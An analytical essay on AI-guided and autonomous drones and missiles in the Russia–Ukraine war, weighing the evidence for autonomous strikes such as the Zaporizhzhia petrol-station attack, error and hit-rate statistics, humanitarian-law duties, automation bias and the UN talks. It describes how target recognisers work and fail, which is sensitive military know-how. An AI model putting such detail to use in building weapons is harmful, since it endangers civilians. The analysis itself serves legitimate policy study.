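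## What has happened when such weapons were used in combat?

Armies and manufacturers now credit AI with many attacks, but few accounts make clear what the software did. Even if a weapon can choose its own target, a person may have picked the target on a particular flight, or the weapon may have flown to stored coordinates. Most of the accounts also come from armies at war or companies trying to sell drones.

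The best-known early case is from Libya, where forces of the Tripoli government pursued the retreating troops of General Khalifa Haftar in 2020. In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya listed the Turkish Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries explosives, among the weapons that had attacked those troops. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon that needed no data link to its operator. It did not show that any Kargu-2 had chosen a target without its operator, or that one had killed anybody, but many news reports concluded that a machine had hunted and killed people by itself for the first time. The head of the company that makes the drone later said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

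In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center made a bolder claim to New Scientist, about a single test near Bakhmut some two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026) gives the distance as 3 to 5 km.

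The drones sent back no live video, according to the news site AI Directory, so nobody watched the attack as it happened. Piloted drones later surveyed the area and found "a couple" of dead soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. But this was an active front, so artillery or another unit's drones could also have killed them. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, because he wants Ukraine to lift its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack and is building a battery of 64 largely automatic interceptors.

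Even if the account is accurate, it shows little about reliability, because software set to attack everything does not have to distinguish soldiers from anyone else. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance has a longer record, but its early results were poor. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. Russia had introduced automatic lock-on with its Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of 2023. In combat footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.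 The footage doesn't show why, but a tracker that jumps from its target to nearby clutter would behave like this. Other videos showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them pursuing camouflaged targets.

A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". It normally worked on long-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters were harder to bring within range of a target. The software also had trouble following moving vehicles, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 m away.

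Both armies turned instead to fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable back to the pilot and so cannot be jammed. Terminal guidance was meant to solve the same problem, so the armies' preference for cable suggests that the software was not yet good enough.

Accounts of the range at which the software can detect targets differ widely. CSIS put the typical range in combat at about 1 km, but this manufacturer's cameras failed at half that distance. One speaker in a Radio Svoboda report on Ukraine's use of AI at the front marvels that the software spots a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not even see. Differences in camera, target size and weather could easily explain the disagreement, but people who quote a range seldom mention them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its training pictures cover various weather conditions and times of day, but it gives no hit rate for fog, rain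 or darkness.

By 2026, more than 70 systems with this technology were in use. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make drones with AI, and wants every drone at the front to have computer vision. When it reported the Brave1 trial in September, the ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, with a human still deciding whether to strike.

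The tenfold increase is hard to interpret because the ministry did not give the starting figure. Drone strikes of all kinds were also increasing. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that units recorded about 105,800 verified strikes in January and more than 200,000 in June. The announcement is therefore consistent with very different shares for AI guidance. If it accounted for 1,000 strikes in January and ten times as many in a month with 200,000 strikes, its share rose from about 1 to 5 per cent. If it accounted for 10,000 in January, its share rose from about 9 to 50 per cent.

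The number of hits can also rise without any improvement in guidance. If a unit makes 300 hits in 1,000 flights and later 3,000 hits in 10,000 flights, its hits have increased tenfold but its hit rate is still 30 per cent. If the 3,000 hits took 20,000 flights, the hit rate has fallen by half, to 15 per cent.

Claimed hit rates depend on which flights the claimant counts. CSIS's estimate that autonomous navigation raised success from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent came partly from companies that sell the product. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 40 before they get near a target. The software locks on in the other 60 cases and hits 45 times. The hit rate is 75 per cent per lock-on, but only 45 per cent per launch. A company could truthfully advertise the 75 per cent and compare it with a 20 per cent hit rate per launch for piloted drones. The software in this example would still be a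 large improvement, but a smaller one than the advertisement implied.

The ministry has published a detection rate for one recogniser, Avengers, although it works on the ground. The software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in video that units share through the DELTA command system, and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry does not say how many false alarms it produces at that detection rate. Developers can train similar software on 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA.

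### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

*AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on 3 July that Russia was sending large numbers of AI-enabled Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The Molniya is a small fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. Conventional drone detectors might give no warning of the AI-enabled version, probably because many of them work by picking up radio signals and it sends none.

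Three days later a Molniya flying in a group of about six headed for a petrol station in the city. According to Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), people had programmed it to fly to that station. Once there, it was to choose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. But it failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On the day of the attack, RBC-Ukraine had reported two dead and nine wounded.

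The claim that the drone was autonomous is based on wreckage. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group was transmitting. The drones carried the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The investigators could read its memory because it was not encrypted. They said it held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code from which they could tell what kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

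These findings differ in how strongly they suggest that the drone could select targets. Without an antenna, the drone couldn't have been steered by radio, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The terrain pictures show only that the drone could navigate by camera. The Jetson Orin computer is more suggestive because it would be more powerful than navigation requires. Molniya drones already use a visual navigation module with a much weaker processor, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. The code is the only direct evidence of target selection, but only the officials' description of it is public.

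It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Kramer attributes it to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider mentions computers from the wreckage of other Russian drones. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computers inside. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but this does not establish what the software did.

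The drones in the group plausibly all had the same equipment, because Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says that Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May. If so, it hardly matters which one the investigators examined. But the conclusion is still an inference by one side in the war.

The evidence is good that no pilot steered the drone by radio, and fairly good that it carried a recogniser for propane tanks. It is unclear whether the recogniser had chosen anything before the drone hit the wall. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS carefully described the attack as the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Other accounts were less careful. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, states that the drone selected and struck the petrol station by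 itself. According to Kramer, people selected the station and the drone missed it.

### What went wrong

Nobody has reported that the recogniser made a mistake, such as taking a water tank or a white van for a propane tank and steering towards it. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the drone's makers had trained it "in virtual reality". Software trained on simulated scenes may well do worse in a real city, but there is no sign that this caused the crash.

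The flight path is a more likely cause. If the building stood between the drone and the tanks, it may have blocked the camera's view of them. The drone would then have crashed while still navigating, before the recogniser had any tanks to detect. Alternatively, the camera may have already found the tanks, and the drone hit the building by flying too directly towards them. A single camera gives the direction of an object but doesn't directly measure its distance, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop or turn sharply to avoid a wall. The drone's video would probably show which happened, but the published accounts don't include any.

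Humans chose the petrol station as a target. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. The reason is unclear, though large, stationary objects that look much the same everywhere would suit a test of immature software.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia suggests that the software chose at most which part of the petrol station to hit, although Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". If everything had worked, the drone would have blown up the station's propane tanks and might have killed more people than it did. Better recognition or steering would have made the attack more accurate, but no less dangerous to the people at the station. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software checked whether anybody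 was near the tanks.

### Tests and wider use on both sides

Russia's experiments appear to go back at least to May 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert said that month that Russian drones were flying in groups of two to six, with onboard Jetson computers and wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another. They reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval, and the expert said Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day. The description closely resembles the later one from Zaporizhzhia, but both came from the Ukrainian side, and the institute still judged that neither army was using AI at scale.

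Ukraine has also been testing such weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were trying out systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Fedorov was in a position to know, and he had little reason to invent a claim that seems to conflict with the ministry's assurances about human decisions. Accounts of his remarks do not cover how many drones flew, what they attacked or how often they chose the wrong target.

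Meduza adds that nobody has reported any deaths from the tests. That is weak evidence that there were none, because Ukrainian investigators cannot visit the places the drones hit in Russian-controlled Crimea, and a drone that flies without a radio link sends back no pictures.

The ministry's September statement that a human makes the decision to strike may not conflict with such tests, because someone who launches a drone to search an area for radar stations has, in a sense, decided to strike. In that sense, the Russians who programmed the Molniya also made the decision. Read this way, the statement does not distinguish terminal guidance from autonomous target selection.

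The largest reported figure is just as ambiguous. In September 2026 an unnamed defence source told the trade publication Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months. The Hornet is an American loitering munition with a range of over 200 km, and its optical system can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that most of the strikes used "AI guidance and targeting", but the source did not make clear whether people chose the targets beforehand. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most of Ukraine's drones follow pre-programmed routes, while pilots still control some of those sent against valuable targets. A drone following such a route to a fuel depot may need image recognition only for the last few hundred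 metres, or not at all.

Several other reports describe drones acting with some independence but do not document them choosing their own targets. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position at night in 2025 and decided among themselves when to strike. People had presumably chosen the position. In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said that their Bumblebee drones could identify a particular target from a stored database and attack it with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua. They did not say how often the drones had attacked without a pilot.

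In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contained a Jetson Orin. By November, Molfar and AIN had cited Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for targets and choose among them. These reports make autonomous target selection more likely, but they describe what the weapons can do and do not identify a strike in which one selected its own target.

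### When one error in four is acceptable

Molfar and AIN argue that the number of such weapons would cancel out even a 25 per cent error rate. That figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the error rate of these weapons in combat. At that rate, each drone would have a 75 per cent chance of hitting the right vehicle, so an army that sent one drone at each of 100 vehicles would destroy about 75. If it sent three at each, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would fail is 0.25³, or 1.6 per cent, so it would destroy about 98. The 200 extra drones would make up for the poor software, and may cost less than a few good missiles.

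The second plan destroys 23 more vehicles than the first, but it also leads to about 75 errors instead of about 25. Some of those drones will crash in a field. If one error in five hits something with civilians in or near it, the number of such strikes rises from 5 to 15. The attacker pays for the drones but does not suffer the harm to those civilians.

Even for the attacker, the argument assumes that the errors are independent. If the software fails on 25 of the 100 vehicles because they are under netting, all three drones fail on the same 25, so the army still destroys only 75 vehicles and makes 75 errors. If the software mistakes a certain kind of bus for a military lorry, sending more drones means that several may hit the same bus.

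An attacker's tolerance for recognition errors probably depends on who is near the target. Close to the front, its own soldiers may be among the victims, and Ukrainian forces refused to let software decide after it had classified one of their soldiers as Russian. Far behind enemy lines, the attacker doesn't have that reason for restraint. Molfar and AIN point out that full autonomy would let Russia attack moving targets there without satellite links or chains of relay stations. Without autonomy or such links, it can hit only objects whose coordinates it already knows. The military lorries that the software would have to recognise there share the roads with the other country's buses and delivery vans.

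Armies have other reasons to limit such errors, including the law, their allies' opinion and the waste of ammunition. Kramer reports that some experts think weapons should be required to have AI, because artillery shells and unguided bombs can't detect what they will hit. That argument is reasonable where a drone replaces a shell that the army would otherwise have fired at the same place. It doesn't apply to a drone used against vehicles on a road no other weapon could have attacked, because without the drone there would have been no attack.

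### Why hits are easier to count than errors

The public record makes these weapons look more accurate than they are, even if every video is genuine, because armies and manufacturers publish successes more often than failures. Suppose a weapon hits its target on 300 of 1,000 flights, and its users publish 20 per cent of the hits and 1 per cent of the failures. The public sees 60 hits and 7 failures, so the weapon appears to succeed about 90 per cent of the time instead of 30. The Lancet that flew into the debris became well known partly because footage of failures is rare.

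Some failures leave no footage to publish, because a drone that loses its radio link stops sending video. Armies therefore have the least footage of the flights that depend most on the software. Reconnaissance drones can sometimes film the result from a distance, but they are more likely to be watching a known target than a farm a kilometre away that the attack drone hit by mistake.

Ukraine's official counts are better than a collection of videos because they include only verified strikes, but they still count only successes. Units receive ePoints for each confirmed strike and can exchange them for drones and other equipment, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026). This gives units another reason to record hits rather than mistakes, and to choose targets that are easy to hit and film.

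Reports of civilian deaths have a different bias. Police, forensic experts and eventually journalists investigate a drone that kills three people in a city, but nobody investigates one that hits an empty shed. Investigators also learn most from drones that fail to explode, which may differ from those that work. And each side mainly investigates the other's weapons, in the territory it controls. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia and the Crimea tests therefore doesn't show that Russian software is more dangerous than Ukrainian software.

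Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many drones flew with the software switched on, how many locked on, what each one hit and in what conditions. Ukraine may have some of this data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reports that since early 2026 units have entered the performance and results of their drone missions in Mission Control, a module of DELTA. The headline figure, more than 6,600 a day, is again a count of hits. When a drone loses its link and nobody sees where it comes down, the unit may be able to record little more than its takeoff.

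## Can machine observation meet the legal duty to tell targets from civilians?

A complete record of hits and errors would not settle whether an army may lawfully use a weapon that chooses its own targets. International humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict, puts duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, and several of these depend on observing the target correctly. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, and the United States is not, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

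### Duties that depend on observation

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, attackers must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a barn qualifies only if, for example, soldiers keep ammunition in it.

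Under the precautions added by Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or has special protection. They must also not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality.

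Under Article 50(1), attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) similarly requires them to presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object is still civilian when they are unsure whether the enemy is using it.

Article 41 forbids attacks on people who are out of the fight. These include prisoners, people too badly wounded to defend themselves, and people who clearly show that they want to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The rule applies if the attacker recognises their condition or should have recognised it in the circumstances.

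None of these articles gives a percentage for how certain an attacker must be. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the person was a combatant. Britain interprets the rule on persons as applying only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. An attack must also be aimed at a specific military objective, but Hughes found nothing in the case law or the official commentary on how confident an attacker must be of this.

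Engineers therefore can't find the right confidence threshold in the treaty. A high score doesn't remove legal doubt either, because a recogniser can give a wrong identification a high score, as the US Air Force found. The doubt that matters in law is a person's, and that person has to know when to trust the score.

### An object and its status

A drone's recogniser can correctly label a soldier as a person, with 0.97 confidence, without detecting that he has put down his rifle and raised both hands to surrender. Developers could train a network to recognise raised hands, but a soldier may also raise them to climb out of a trench or wave to a comrade, and people surrender in other ways. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to the Ukrainian drones overhead that he wanted to give up. The pilots had to interpret his gestures and find a way to answer. They dropped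 him a note telling him to follow a drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines.

Wounded soldiers are even harder to identify. Someone lying motionless in a field may be wounded, dead, asleep or taking aim, and a single picture may not show which.

The same difficulty arises with vehicles. If a tank's crew climbs out to surrender, a recogniser that looks for tanks will still correctly detect a tank. The tank remains a military objective, but the crew members are no longer lawful targets.

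A recogniser might correctly label an enemy tank and an ambulance 30 m away from it. The attacker may destroy the tank but has to consider whether the explosion would kill patients, whether that harm would be excessive, and whether waiting two minutes for the ambulance to leave would avoid it. The labels alone are not enough to answer these questions. Software could follow a cautious rule, such as never attacking within 100 m of an ambulance, which would spare the patients but let some tanks escape. The rule works only if the recogniser detects the ambulance.

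The red cross on an ambulance may not help a drone much in recognising it. If each camera pixel covers 1 m at 1,000 m, a cross 1 m wide is two pixels wide at 500 m and eight at 125 m. A drone flying at 30 m/s travels that last 125 m in about four seconds. A thermal camera may not show a painted cross at all, because the paint is usually about as warm as the metal around it.

A clear view of the red cross on an ambulance doesn't prove that the ambulance is still legally protected. It can lose its protection if soldiers use it to carry ammunition, though normally only after the other side has given a warning and the soldiers have ignored it. An aerial camera can't show whether anyone gave that warning.

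### The argument against relying on machine vision

One argument, which draws on both Hughes and the ICRC, runs as follows.

1. To decide whether they may attack something, people have to judge it in context.
2. A sensor records only how things look.
3. Recognisers fail unpredictably when the context changes.
4. So the people who launch an autonomous weapon cannot foresee its effects, and cannot carry out their legal duties.

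The need for context is greatest for people and for objects that either side might use, such as pickups and barns, and least for tanks and warships. A commander can also make part of the judgement before launch. Hughes cites a suggestion by the legal scholar William Boothby that, in autonomous attacks, the duty of precaution extends to those who evaluate the intelligence, choose the search area and the targets, and enter the data. Judgements made before launch work for facts that stay true during the flight, but they don't cover a soldier who surrenders ten minutes after launch. If nobody is watching, such a change can't "become apparent" to a person who could call off the attack.

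Sensors can record what an object does over time as well as how it looks. A drone might film a lorry for ten minutes and record it stopping at three gun positions. Hughes's 2020 claim that deep learning cannot comprehend context also looks too sweeping now, because large general models can often describe what the people in a picture are doing. But those models are far too big to run on a small drone, and some relevant facts, such as whose orders a driver is following, may not be visible in the picture, even to a person.

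There is strong evidence that machine vision fails unpredictably, including the radar experiments with new scenes. Hughes dismissed methods of adapting a network to new surroundings as suitable only for simple data. These methods worked better in later experiments than his assessment implied, but detectors adapted to artificial haze still did much worse in real fog.

But the conclusion doesn't follow in every case. A gunner can't foresee exactly where a shell will land, but knows the aim point and roughly how far shells stray from it, and can check who is within that distance. Someone who launches an autonomous drone knows the search area but not which object in it the drone will attack. This hardly matters if the area contains only enemy armour, but if it contains a village, the user has to consider every car and tractor there a possible target, with no reliable figure for how likely the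 drone is to attack each one.

The argument is therefore convincing for weapons that search among civilians, or that target people who may be wounded or surrendering. It is much weaker for a few other uses, as its supporters acknowledge. Hughes accepts that deep-learning recognisers could comply with the law in "very narrow circumstances", and the ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could do so "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

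A commander who launches an autonomous weapon outside those circumstances may also be personally responsible. Hughes cites another lawyer, Ford, who compares a commander who can't control the weapon to one who lets drunk or unstable subordinates operate.

### People make these mistakes too

Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that human operators may do worse. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing. In August 2021 American analysts watched a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours and mistook the water containers in it for explosives. The drone strike that followed killed ten civilians, including seven children.

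A recogniser that reported "car, people, containers" in Kabul would have been right. The analysts erred in interpreting the context, the task that critics of machine vision want to leave to people.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of this case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot need not fire in self-defence, feels no fear or anger, and would not twist new information to fit its expectations, as people under stress do. He hoped that future robots would follow the laws of war better than soldiers, though he did not claim they would be perfect, and he later supported a moratorium until they could meet that standard.

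Arkin's last point now looks doubtful, because a network that has learned to associate tanks with sand also interprets new images based on old ones, possibly without anyone knowing.

The self-defence argument supports using unmanned weapons in general, not autonomous ones in particular. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, while a machine in the soldier's place could wait without risking the soldier's life. The pilot of an FPV drone can also risk losing the drone, because the pilot is several kilometres away, so handing the decision to software removes little danger to the pilot.

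Russia made a similar claim at a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, two months after the strike on Zaporizhzhia. Its delegate said that these weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate also said that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

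To find out whether the software makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, normally drone pilots, researchers would have to test both on the same missions in the same weather. The pilots should have the information they have in practice, such as the positions of friendly patrols. The test would need to include surrendering soldiers, ambulances and civilian look-alikes as well as tanks, and correct decisions not to attack should count towards the score. It should also include pilots assisted by recognition software, because they may do better than either alone. The published comparison between soldiers and Maven measured how well each recognised objects, not how well each judged legal status.

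Such a comparison would need data from many attacks. If pilots choose a wrong target in 4 per cent of attacks and the software does so in 2 per cent, researchers would need about 1,100 attacks by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

A lower error rate could still mean more victims. Pilots who make 1,000 attacks with a 4 per cent error rate strike 40 wrong targets. If software halves the error rate but lets an army make 3,000 attacks, the army strikes 60 wrong targets.

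### Why confirmation by a person may not be enough

One compromise is for the software to propose targets and a person to confirm each one. According to the ICRC, a 2017 survey counted 50 existing systems that use target recognition to support human decisions in this way. Human confirmation would remove many errors if the person judged every proposal independently.

But people tend to trust a machine that is usually right (automation bias). In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and did worse on the monitoring task than participants without it. They also followed the aid's wrong advice even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

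Suppose a recogniser proposes 100 wrong targets during a campaign. An operator who examines each one and spots nine errors in ten would reject 90 of them. An operator who examines only one in five with the same accuracy, and approves the rest unexamined, would reject 18 and approve the other 82.

More accurate software might make operators check its proposals less carefully. An operator has to check them when half are wrong, but if only one in 200 is wrong, the operator may approve proposals for days without seeing an error, and the next wrong one will probably look much like the others. Hughes warns that software which only appears to comply with the law would still seem highly accurate, and so encourage operators to trust it.

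The ICRC also describes a "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility to the machine because they see it as a legitimate authority. Having an operator confirm the machine's decision can then reduce the care people take, even though it makes the process look more careful.

As a partial remedy, the software could hide its label until the operator has made a judgement, or testers could insert known errors to see whether operators catch them. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always receives an alert and has enough time to intervene before an attack. These measures all take seconds that a fast-moving attack may not allow, and they need a radio link, which the enemy may be jamming.

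### Limits on targets, place and time

Another approach is to accept that recognisers make errors and restrict where those errors can do harm. Most autonomous weapons in use when the ICRC wrote in 2019 were restricted in this way. They mainly defended ships and bases against incoming missiles and other projectiles, attacked only objects, operated for limited periods, and nearly always had a human supervisor.

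The most detailed international draft is the *Rolling text* (2025), which the GGE on LAWS, a UN group of governmental experts, had provisionally agreed on by that December. It covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, even if a person set the target's parameters. It would therefore cover the Zaporizhzhia drone if the drone was meant to pick out a propane tank by itself.

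The draft would ban the use of such weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also says states should restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, and it calls for timely deactivation. These limits help with different parts of the perception problem.

| Limit | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
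| Only objects that are military by nature | Fewer questions about status | Look-alikes, and people near the object |
| Only a small area that people have checked | Fewer civilians, and a more familiar background | Anyone who enters later |
| Only a short time | Less chance that the scene will change | Changes within minutes, such as a surrender |
| Only a few attacks | Less harm from a repeated error | The error itself |
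| Human supervision | A chance to stop a wrong attack | Jamming, lack of time, automation bias |

The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the search. Suppose six civilian vehicles an hour enter the search area, and the recogniser misclassifies 1 per cent of them as targets. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3 per cent in half an hour, when three vehicles enter, and about 76 per cent in a day, when 144 enter.

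A limit on the number of attacks is more valuable if the errors are not independent. A weapon whose recogniser mistakes one model of bus for an army lorry could attack every bus of that model in an evacuation convoy, but if it were allowed only a single attack, it would hit one.

A search for warships in open water far from shipping lanes combines several of these limits. The targets are large, the background is plain, and there may be few civilians for many kilometres. Radars are also good targets for this approach because their signals are distinctive. A stretch of desert would also be suitable if someone had recently checked it for civilians. But a warship's crew may surrender and a shepherd may cross the desert, so the limits reduce the need for judgement without removing it.

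The draft recommends that states restrict these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out using them to target people, whose status is hardest to judge. But the recommendation is not a ban, and it doesn't address how to treat an object that is military only because of its current use.

Deactivation is also a problem, because jamming can block a command to stop. Only a built-in mechanism such as a timer would then work. The draft allows either method.

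Under an earlier version, states were to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of these words. Under the December draft, users should still be able to anticipate and control the effects. That covers most of what "predictable" meant, and tight limits might make it possible even with a network that nobody can explain. Losing "traceable" matters more, because the draft also requires states to investigate incidents, and investigators can't do much if the weapon keeps no record of its recogniser's output.

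The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after further changes. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. The December draft had used the phrase "human judgement and control". With the words reordered, "human" may describe only the judgement, which would leave room for control by software.

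### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability also caused a dispute between the US military and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive explained why on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he said that current frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist.

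According to Amodei, the Pentagon replied that it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their products. He said it threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a supply chain risk, and force it to drop the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

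The statement is more credible because the company risked losing government contracts by making it. But it gives no error rates, and it concerns large general models, while the drones at the front use small specialised recognisers. The general models have also improved since February, including at visual tasks.

"Any lawful use" also leaves the question open, because whether a use is lawful depends partly on whether the weapon can distinguish its targets well enough where the army intends to use it. The two sides were really disagreeing about who should judge that. The Pentagon has its own testing rules and knows its missions better, while the developer may know more about how its model fails.

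### Geneva, November 2026

In November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members, met in Geneva to decide what should follow the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the September report understated progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

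The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of talks in detail. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was no longer in the text.

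The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

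The existing duties still apply in the meantime. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to review the legality of a new weapon, but governments conduct their own reviews and seldom publish them. Two governments could therefore examine the same target-recognition system and reach opposite conclusions about where an army may use it.

Løvold expects the states that want binding rules to pursue them elsewhere, which Russia says would be counterproductive. Opponents of landmines did so and got a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
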